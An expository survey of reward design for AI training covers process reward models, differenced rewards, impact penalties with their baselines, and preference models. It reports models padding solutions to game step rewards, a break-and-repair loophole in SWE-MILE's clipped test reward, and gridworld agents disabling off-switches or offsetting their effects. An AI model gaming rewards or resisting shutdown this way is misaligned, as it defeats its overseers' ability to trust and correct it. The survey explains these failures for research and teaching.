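A language model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning often gets a reward only for a correct final answer. If a thirty-line solution ends in a wrong answer, the reward doesn't show which line went wrong. A *process reward model* is a second model that provides this information by scoring every step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers first trained such models on steps labelled by hand, then cut the cost by producing labels automatically.

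Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled the steps of sample solutions automatically. Another model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. A step that only announces a plan doesn't make the right answer harder to reach, so it will usually count as correct, and the process reward model learns to score it highly.

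If the training reward is the sum of the step scores, every harmless step increases the total reward. Similarly, a heater rewarded each minute with the room's temperature could increase its total reward by increasing the number of minutes counted. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six empty steps scored at 0.9 each were worth 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

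The model trained this way learned to pad. When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 and so on, it wrote the steps "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the process reward model scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps contained a single word or an emoji, and some of them scored only 0.12 to 0.20. Every score above zero still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

### What differencing repaired

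Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so good steps earn nothing and poor steps lose points. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last working step keeps its whole score, and the final step earns only the reward for a correct answer. With three working steps scored s₁, s₂ and s₃, the total is

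(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + s₃ = s₁

The sum telescopes to the first step's score, which is at most 1 however long the solution is.

The table gives results on MATH, a test of competition problems, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The middle column shows results when the model always picks the most likely next word, and the last column shows results when it picks each word at random according to its probability.

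| Reward during training | Correct, likeliest words (%) | Correct, random picks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The figures for summed scores come from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy was worse in later passes. Delta prevented the collapse, but scored only 0.1 points higher than the plain correctness reward in the middle column and 0.9 higher in the last. A difference of 0.1 points is about five problems in a test of 5,000 and could easily be chance. Clip and Delta together raised the first kind of accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points over the correctness reward in five of the six models tested, and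 lowered it by 0.4 in the sixth. Differencing therefore made the step scores safe to use, but the gains were too small to show that the scores help much.

Delta also differs from an ordinary reward for improvement because it subtracts the later score from the earlier one. A solution whose scores fall from 0.8 to 0.6 earns 0.2 for that step. Training depends on the sum of the rewards from each step onwards, which under Delta equals the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. Later steps therefore can't add to an earlier step's credit.

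The formula still leaves a small incentive to keep writing. The final step gets credit only for the answer, while an extra working step also gets its own score, and the penalty for adding it falls on the step before it. Adding Clip removes this incentive because clipped scores are never above zero.

### Software agents and their tests

By 2026, researchers were applying the idea to software agents, language models that search, edit and test code over dozens of turns. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for changes in the share of relevant files it has found and in the state of the tests. The tests measure progress without depending on another model's judgement.

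A file counts 0.2 when its path appears in search results and 1 when the agent has read it. The count never falls, so reading the file again earns nothing. For bug fixes, the test score is the share of failing tests that now pass, minus a penalty if any previously passing tests now fail. The penalty is 0.1 plus half the share of previously passing tests that broke. The reward weights the file count by 0.05 and the test score by 0.2.

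Suppose a task has 4 failing tests and 200 passing ones. An edit that repairs two of the failing tests earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An edit that breaks ten of the passing tests loses 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.025) = 0.025, and undoing it earns the 0.025 back, so breaking code and then repairing it earns nothing overall.

Running the tests after every edit would normally slow the agent down. SWE-MILE instead repeats each edit in a second copy of the repository and tests it there while the agent keeps working. This added about two seconds to each bug-fixing attempt.

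Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model and tested it on two sets of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. They also removed parts of the reward one at a time.

| Training | Solved, Verified (%) | Solved, Pro (%) | Turns per task, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |
| Without files | 62.0 | 38.0 | 87.3 |
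| Without tests | 60.7 | 35.8 | 96.4 |
| Without either | 59.4 | 34.7 | 115.5 |

The best competing method, in which a language model judges each attempt, solved 60.5% and 36.6% of problems and took 117.3 turns on Verified. The turn counts are most relevant to padding. Training without the progress rewards made the agent's work about 36 turns longer, while the full method kept it close to its original length and solved more problems.

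None of these comparisons includes an agent rewarded at every turn for the level of its test score, so they can't separate the benefit of rewarding changes in the score from the benefit of knowing the test results. Cui and colleagues also report each method's best saved version as judged on the benchmarks themselves, which probably inflates all the scores a little.

### A limit that reopens the loop

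SWE-MILE uses a different formula when the agent has to write a whole repository from a description. It then measures progress by the number of tests passed, which a single edit can change a lot. To keep rewards moderate, Cui and colleagues count at most 6 tests lost and 3 gained in any step, and multiply the result by 0.1.

Suppose an agent breaks 12 tests with one edit and then repairs them three at a time.

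| Step | Actual change in tests passed | Change that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Break 12 tests | −12 | −6 |
| First repair | +3 | +3 |
| Second repair | +3 | +3 |
| Third repair | +3 | +3 |
| Fourth repair | +3 | +3 |
| Total | 0 | +6 |

The code is back where it started, but the agent has gained a net 6 points, or 0.6 after scaling. The part of the training signal that reflects final success always lies between −1 and 1, so 0.6 is not negligible. These figures follow from the published formula, and Cui and colleagues do not report any agent behaving this way.

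Two other features of the method work against the loop. First, training adjusts each step according to that step's own credit, and SWE-MILE passes only a small part of later rewards back to earlier steps. Even if the four repairs follow immediately, the edit that broke the tests still has a credit of about −4.1 before scaling, so training discourages it. Second, the method merges some consecutive edits to the same files and counts only their net effect, so the breaking edit and its repairs would often cancel out.

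The limit also gives agents more credit for honest work done in small pieces. One edit that makes 30 tests pass counts as 3, while ten edits that each add 3 count as 30. The trained agents still took fewer turns on NL2Repo-Bench, a test of writing whole repositories. They took 90.2 turns per task, compared with 107.3 before training and 124.3 after training on final success alone. Their average score rose from 25.7 to 33.1, compared with 28.0 after training on final success alone.

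A designer could remove both incentives by compressing the measure of progress before taking differences. If progress were the square root of the number of tests passed, large jumps would still earn moderate rewards, but the rewards around any loop would add up to zero and splitting an edit would earn nothing extra.

### Progress measures built into the task

Tests show whether parts of a program work, but many long tasks have no tests for their intermediate stages. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, solved this by constructing 1,170 training tasks backwards. In one, a program generates a correct set of shop records and damages the files in known ways, and the agent has to rebuild a clean database. Because the correct result of every stage is known, the program can score the agent's files from 0 to 1 after each turn. A stage can't score higher than the lowest-scoring stage it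 depends on, so correct totals calculated from a wrong table don't count.

The agent earns 0.25 times each change in this score, plus 1 if it submits a fully correct result. Every task starts at zero, so the changes add up to the final score. Hu and colleagues deliberately drop the policy-invariance theorem's requirement that the potential be set to zero at the end, because their training method learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail and earn the same reward, it learns nothing. With eight attempts and a 5% chance of success on each, all of them fail 66% of the time. With a 1% chance, all of them fail 92% of the time.

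The drawback of keeping the final score is that an agent that succeeds less often can earn more on average, even though any successful attempt still earns more than any failed one. Suppose one agent succeeds 10% of the time and nearly finishes whenever it fails, while another succeeds 25% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The first averages about 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.35, and the second 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31. Hu and colleagues show that this reversal is possible only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

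The 27-billion-parameter model's average score on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam rose from 0.33 to 0.40, and the number of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from three to five. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved five, but its average score was much higher, at 0.62. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the training did not target, the share of the smaller model's attempts that succeeded rose from 4% to 10%.

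Hu and colleagues also compared changes with levels directly, in a smaller model on the same 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. In the table, "turn by turn" training compared each turn with the same turn of other attempts, and "pooled" training compared each turn with an average over whole attempts.

| Reward | Average score | Average of best scores in five attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
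| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Final success only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Final success and changes in progress, turn by turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Final success and changes in progress, pooled | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Final success and level of progress, turn by turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |

Rewarding the level produced longer attempts than rewarding changes, and more of them ran out of space before the agent submitted anything. This is the expected padding, but the average score was the same, and the number of tasks solved differed by one. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the level version passed no credit back from later turns. Each turn's credit for progress was then its own score, which is also what each step gets under Delta. Whether a reward is written as a level or a change therefore matters less than what each step's credit adds up to.

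*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses differences to train the scoring model instead of to define the reward. The model learns to predict two targets: the chance of eventual success after each action, and how much that chance changed from the previous action. If the true chances after two consecutive actions are 0.5 and 0.6, predictions of 0.7 and 0.8 miss the first target but meet the second, because both pairs rise by 0.1.

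In a simulated online shop, an agent that used this scoring model to choose among candidate actions succeeded in 76.0% of tasks with the largest search, compared with 54.5% when the scoring model was trained only on the chance of success. In a grid-navigation game, the gap was under one point. Removing the second target lowered performance, but most of these tests used the scores only to choose among actions. That gives an agent less opportunity to exploit the scoring model than training does, because in training it can adapt to the model's mistakes over thousands of attempts. Xi and colleagues also ran one training experiment and reported steadier improvement than with other scoring models.

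### Other ways to remove the incentive

Another remedy, *minimum-form credit*, values each step at the lowest score from that step onwards. The next table compares it with the other methods on a solution with three working steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. In the last two columns, the model adds twenty filler steps before giving its answer.

| How the step scores count | No filler | Filler scored 0.95 | Filler scored 0.2 |
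|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.3 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, threshold 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10.1 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Averaging removes the reward for adding bad filler, but not for adding filler that scores well. Gao and colleagues found that averaging, or subtracting a penalty for each step, could still give a repetitive version of a solution a higher score than the original. If the total is instead the lowest step score, filler can never raise it, and bad filler lowers it.

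Using the minimum treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. That suits a proof, where one false line invalidates the conclusion, but not many agent tasks. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and immediately goes back. Under the minimum, the bad click still determines the credit of every step before it, whereas with differences the recovery cancels the loss. Under the minimum, a single mistakenly low score from the scoring model can also outweigh a long run of good work.

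Differencing assumes that the score follows real progress and that the reward counts falls in the score as fully as rises. SWE-MILE's limits break the second condition. Delta depends less on the later scores being right, because they cancel in the total. But this also means the total can't be used to distinguish a good solution from one that only starts well.

A designer can also fade out the step rewards during training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* on a model that edits film trailers, with another AI model scoring each turn. Training compared each turn's score with the average for the same turn in other attempts instead of adding the scores up. An extra turn therefore brought no automatic gain, but the editing model still padded its work.

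| Reward | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Finished trailer only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Finished trailer and step scores throughout | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Finished trailer and step scores, faded out | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Late in a training run that used step scores throughout, the model kept gathering evidence and often never committed to a result. Each look at the footage could be sensible by itself, and the step scores kept rising while the quality of the finished work fell. Removing the sum is therefore not enough if the scoring model gives high scores to useful-looking actions without accounting for the limit on how many the agent can take.

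Fading assumes that the step scores teach good habits early, that those habits last, and that the reward for the finished work is adequate from then on. Someone also has to know when to stop using the step scores. Zhao and colleagues reduced their weight to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates, a period they chose after seeing the run with a constant weight go wrong. Most of the gain over rewarding only the finished trailer came from the longest kind of task, adding sound and transitions, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the other three kinds, the two methods scored nearly the same, averaging 0.568 and 0.559, so the extra tool calls seem to have helped mainly on long tasks.

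## Against which baseline should an AI system's side effects be measured?

A robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. A designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the room also holds lamps, rugs and people, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. An *impact penalty* instead subtracts points for any large difference the robot makes. In the version from Krakovna and colleagues described earlier, the penalty is β·d(s; s′), a weight times the distance from a baseline state. The weight can be set so that the robot still breaks eggs when making an omelette earns a lot of reward, but goes around a vase when walking through it would save only a second.

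### One world, three baselines

Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. In a world without chance, the three baselines introduced earlier have these formulas at time t:

| Baseline | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world as the agent found it |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = I(I(…I(s₀))), with I applied t times | The world if the agent had never acted |
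| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action |

A simple example shows how the baselines differ. It combines two examples from Krakovna and colleagues with one from *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Victoria Krakovna later published under the name Vika (2020). A robot works in a restaurant for ten steps. A conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a diner, who will eat it at step 3. The belt also carries a vase, which will fall off the end and break at step 5. The robot earns 20 points, once, for taking the vase off the belt. To reach the belt, it has to open a door at step 1, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a plant at step 8.

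The robot should leave the sushi alone, keep the vase safe and close the door. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step for each object (sushi, vase and plant) whose condition differs from the baseline. None of the baselines produces the right behaviour in all three cases.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the diner | Keeps it safe | Closes it |
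| Inaction | Leaves it | Puts it back to break | Closes it |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it | Keeps it safe | Leaves it open |

Under the starting-state baseline, the robot loses 8 points if the diner eats the sushi, because the sushi is not in its starting condition from step 3 to step 10. The robot can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Researchers call it *interference* when an agent blocks a change that it did not cause.

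With the inaction baseline, the robot leaves the sushi alone because the diner would have eaten it anyway. But the vase would have broken at step 5, so rescuing it brings a penalty of 6 points by step 10. If the robot collects its 20 points and then puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 6, the penalty falls to 1 point. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own effects to get closer to the baseline. The same incentive makes the robot close the door, since a fallen plant would add 3 points to the penalty.

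The stepwise baseline removes both incentives. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. But the open door has also become part of the baseline. When the plant falls at step 8, the robot receives no penalty, because the plant would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing at that step.

### Effects that come later

Designers can detect delayed effects with *inaction rollouts*. After each action, a model of the world predicts two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does nothing for that step. In both, the agent does nothing afterwards. When the robot opens the door, the plant falls only in the first future, so the robot receives a penalty immediately. Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every later step k and weight each comparison by (1 − γ)γᵏ. The plant falls seven steps after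 the door opens, and the weights from that step onwards add up to γ⁷. At γ = 0.99, opening the door therefore incurs 93% of the penalty for knocking the plant over directly.

Even with the rollout, the robot has no reason to close the door. The penalty for the plant applies when the door opens, and closing the door does not cancel it. If every difference counts, closing the door adds another penalty, because it changes the plant's future from fallen to standing.

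In a more dangerous case from Vika's post, a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout predicts the collision as soon as the car accelerates, so the penalty applies then, whether or not the car later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking would probably add a penalty. The inaction baseline, in which the car never sets off, would give the agent a reason to brake.

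### Measuring the distance from the baseline

Counting sushi, vases and plants requires a list of what matters, which an impact penalty is meant to make unnecessary. A more general approach checks whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. However, this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases brings the same penalty as breaking one.

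Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

R(x; y) is the reachability of y from x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 otherwise. In the discounted version, it shrinks with the number of steps needed. Suppose a room has ten vases, each either intact or broken, which makes 1,024 possible states. Breaking one vase puts half of the states permanently out of reach, a deviation of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the deviation to 0.75, and a third to 0.875.

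Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which measures how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary* goals, which the agent does not actually pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the largest return the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is

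R(s, a) − λ · (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. If three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing, and 7, 6 and 5 after the action, the differences are 3, 0 and 1. The penalty is then 4/20 = 0.2 times λ.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that breaking equipment or wedging a box into a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. In most of their tests, five random goals were enough.

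AUP penalises both gains and losses in ability, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. This matters when an agent is about to be switched off. If the agent disables the off-switch, it keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. That is a gain compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it.

The off-switch also shows how much a rollout can matter. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. In a one-step comparison, the difference is only 1 point, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step. In a rollout, the agent keeps doing nothing and shuts down, so the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at γ = 0.996.

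### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines on learning agents in small grids. One grid has the sushi belt and another has the vase belt. In a third, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. The table gives results for discounted relative reachability, averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent showed the desired behaviour, and 0 means it showed the undesired behaviour.

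| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting-state baseline | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Inaction baseline | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

For each penalty and grid, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that worked best on a score the agent couldn't see. A real designer would not have that score, so the successes overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. The failures are more convincing, because none of the eight weights prevented them. Taking the sushi or putting back the vase doesn't reduce the task reward, so even a small penalty is enough to make the agent do either.

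The agent did not offset its actions when the penalty used undiscounted reachability and counted only losses of reachability. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it brought no penalty for the agent to offset.

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five grids, using agents that planned ahead with a perfect model of the world. The table shows which side effects occurred.

| Penalty | Crate stuck in corner | Person bumped | Off-switch disabled | Vase put back | Pallet blocked |
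|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, stepwise inaction baseline | No | No | No | No | No |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The two sets of experiments gave similar results for interference and offsetting, but not for off-switches. With a starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. None of these grids has a case like the restaurant door, where a good agent would need to undo a delayed effect of its own, so the stepwise baseline can score perfectly on them and still have that weakness.

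### Tests in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its reward, but the researchers measure how much the agent disrupts them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

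They trained agents with a starting-state penalty of λ points for each cell that changed from its original condition. The agent got the points back if the cell changed back. In levels without spawners, this helped a little. On the removal task, setting λ to 1 reduced disruption of the green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19, but the share of the task completed also fell, from 0.76 to 0.70. The next table shows the removal task with spawners. The yellow measure is about 0.1 even if the agent touches nothing, because the yellow patterns are random.

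| Weight λ | Share of task completed | Disruption of green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At weights of 0.5 and 1, the agents interfered on a large scale, destroying new yellow cells to bring the grid closer to its starting state. At 1.5, they had almost no effect, good or bad.

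In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with the stepwise baseline and no rollouts. Their single auxiliary goal came from a neural network that compressed the agent's view of the grid into one number. They compared AUP with a similar penalty measured against the starting state and with training on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | Starting-state penalty, compared with AUP |
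|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | Higher | 28% | Lower reward, also few side effects |
| Remove patterns, easy | About equal | About 75% | Lower reward, far fewer side effects |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Lower reward, fewer side effects |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The starting state is a good baseline when only the agent changes the world. The simpler penalty prevented more harm in two of the three tasks of this kind, but it failed where the world changed by itself. The two penalties also measure deviation differently, so the baseline may not explain the whole gap. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used in training. AUP agents stopped moving when the penalty weight was high enough.

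### Harm that adds up

The stepwise inaction baseline moves with the state of the world, so the penalty is a change objective with no restoring force. Each harmful effect is penalized once and then becomes part of the baseline for the next action. If the agent's effects are random, the state can wander from its original condition, as any level can when a controller regulates only its changes. If the task rewards effects in one direction, the harm grows steadily.

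Suppose a robot makes 100 trips past a lawn of 100 square metres. Each short cut across the grass earns 3 points and kills one square metre, which doesn't grow back. The penalty is 2 points per dead square metre, and later points aren't discounted. With the stepwise baseline, every crossing is worth 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the robot crosses on every trip and destroys the lawn. With the inaction baseline, the penalty for each dead square metre applies again on every later trip. A crossing on the second-to-last trip would gain 3 points and lose 4, so the robot crosses only on the last trip.

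Raising the stepwise penalty above 3 points would protect the lawn but also prevent a single harmless crossing. A designer who will accept a little damage but not a lot needs a penalty that grows with the total. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 times the square of the dead area at the end of the last trip, compared with the original lawn. The sixteenth crossing would add 0.1 × (16² − 15²) = 3.1 points, so the robot stops after 15. If the designer squares each trip's change instead, every crossing adds only 0.1 points, and the robot destroys the lawn.

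A threshold has a similar effect. A designer might ignore differences below two square metres because predictions of what would have happened are uncertain. No crossing is then penalised under the stepwise baseline, whereas under the inaction baseline the accumulated damage passes the threshold after two crossings.

Relative reachability has a similar problem. In the room with ten vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the deviation, but breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001. An agent that has already broken several vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest. AUP's penalty shrinks less because the formula divides by the agent's current abilities, so halving them from 100 to 50 adds the same penalty as halving them from 2 to 1.

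The missing restoring force is easiest to see in the case of repair. The next table adds a different penalty from Naiff and Goel, which scores the change in distance from a baseline such as inaction.

| Penalty | Killing a square metre of lawn | Reseeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, every change counts | Lose 2 points once | Lose 2 more |
| Stepwise, only losses count | Lose 2 points once | No effect |
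| Inaction, applied on every trip | Lose 2 points per trip | The penalty stops |
| Change in distance from inaction | Lose 2 points once | Get 2 points back |

In the last row, the changes telescope when summed, so the total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. This gives the robot a reason to repair damage, even though each step's penalty is a difference. But the restaurant robot would also have a reason to put the vase back on the belt before the end, because a restoring force towards the inaction baseline acts on good effects as well as bad ones.

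### Plans that restrict themselves

An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that impact penalties can produce this behaviour. For example, AUP's only auxiliary goal might be to reach a red button, with a value of 0.9ᵈ, where d is the fewest steps the robot needs to get there. The robot starts seven steps from the button, comes within three steps of it, and ends seven steps away again. The value rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and then falls back, so the penalties add up to 0.50, ignoring the scaling and with λ set to 1.

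Now suppose the robot can first lock itself out of the button for 20 steps, without taking any time. The earliest it could reach the button is then 21 steps away, which lowers the value to 0.11 and brings a single penalty of 0.37. While the lock holds, walking closer doesn't let the robot reach the button any sooner, so the walk adds no penalty. The lock's expiry adds none either, because it would happen even if the robot did nothing. Locking itself out therefore reduces the robot's total penalty by 0.13, even though it never intended to reach the button.

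*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) traces the problem to the deviation measure rather than the resetting baseline. AUP depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so the agent can lower the penalty by limiting those actions. A measure that depends only on the state of the world gives no such incentive, whichever baseline the designer uses. Armstrong adds that describing the lock as part of the world's state would make the agent formally consistent, but the agent would still have a reason to use the lock.

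A reader of the post replied that the trick fails if the penalty calculation ignores the lock and treats the agent as still having all its abilities. This fix would work for a lock the designer has foreseen. But the agent can also leave its own abilities unchanged and build a second agent that it does not control. Naiff and Goel explain that this gets around penalties on gaining ability, but not penalties on losing it.

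### When doing nothing is the wrong default

A car on a motorway will crash if the agent driving it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road the stepwise baseline therefore includes a crash at every moment, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone has to define that for each task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans consider this an open problem for any task that needs continuous control in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.

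Doing nothing can also mean leaving someone in danger. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, trained agents in grids with large vats, some with a person trapped inside. The agents earned reward only for reaching a goal, and the side-effect penalty used the stepwise baseline and counted only losses. In a grid with an empty vat in the way, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to over 99%. But when a person was trapped in that vat, the penalty cut rescues from 99% to 0.3%, because without it the agents had freed the person only by smashing through the vat. Adding a reward for improving the person's situation brought rescues back above 99%.

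Vika's post proposes keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. In the restaurant, the designer could replace the single reward of 20 points with 2 points for every step the vase is safe. Keeping the vase would then earn the robot 2 points per step and lose it 1, so it would keep the vase. The robot earns nothing for the fallen plant, so it would still close the door.

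Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the penalty for real harm. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, and using a rollout at that moment to catch delayed effects. The rescued vase would then be part of the new baseline. The restaurant robot would have a reason to close the door before taking the vase, but not afterwards.

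Naiff and Goel suggest measuring inaction over a limited period. They argue that undoing a recent temporary change, such as an open door, is usually desirable, but reversing an old one can cause severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. By this argument, a restoring force can also be dangerous if it pulls the world back towards a state it left long ago.

Even with the right baseline, a penalty on side effects does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant's controller that is penalized according to the mass of the plant's waste. The controller might choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. In chaotic environments, any action eventually changes a great deal, so a large penalty weight stops the agent from acting and a small one may not prevent real harm.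 Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action instead of comparing two exact futures, but they knew of no method that did so.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have published little on penalising language-model agents for departing from a baseline. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that work on these agents has mostly looked for risky actions during evaluation. It gives examples of safeguards, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

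Other recent work penalises specific kinds of harm. *RLVP* (2026) rewards agents for finishing a task and penalises steps that break a checkable rule, such as a ban on repeating a request that someone has just refused. In its simplified administration and customer-service tasks, nearly all attempts became violation-free while success stayed high. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents received requests for favours that could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the share that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Neither penalty needs a baseline, because someone has already decided what counts as harm.

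*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the method most similar to AUP. Several weaker models or simple programs, called overseers, score each action that a stronger agent proposes. They also score a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores, and the method picks the action that maximizes value to the agent minus λ times the penalty. The method does not require retraining the agent.

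The method also adjusts the weight as it goes:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is 1 if the last action was a violation and 0 if not, α is the acceptable rate of violations, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so the weight holds steady when one action in twenty is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate cannot exceed the target if the agent stops causing violations when the weight is high enough. In tests on software problems with a deliberately misaligned agent, and on text-based games with ethical choices, violation rates closely matched the targets.

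The adjustments add up past errors, so this is integral control of the violation rate. It removes the need to choose a weight in advance, as long as someone can detect violations after they happen. But it controls how often new violations occur, not how much damage has accumulated. A file the agent deleted an hour ago is missing whether the agent now acts or does nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to restore it.

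## What happens to a model trained only on which answer is better?

Side-effect penalties compare an agent's action with a baseline that someone has to construct. When developers train a language model on preferences, the baseline for each answer is another answer to the same prompt. A person or a second model reads both and picks the better one. The data don't show whether either answer was good.

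To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

chance that A beats B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, A wins 73% of comparisons. It also wins 73% if the scores are 103 and 102, or −7 and −8. So any number of comparisons can determine only the differences between the scores for a prompt, not their level. The level can also vary from prompt to prompt, so an answer that scores 5 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 3 on another.

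In the older way of using these scores, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the open level does no harm. Developers first fit a reward model that predicts the scores, then train the language model to maximise

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

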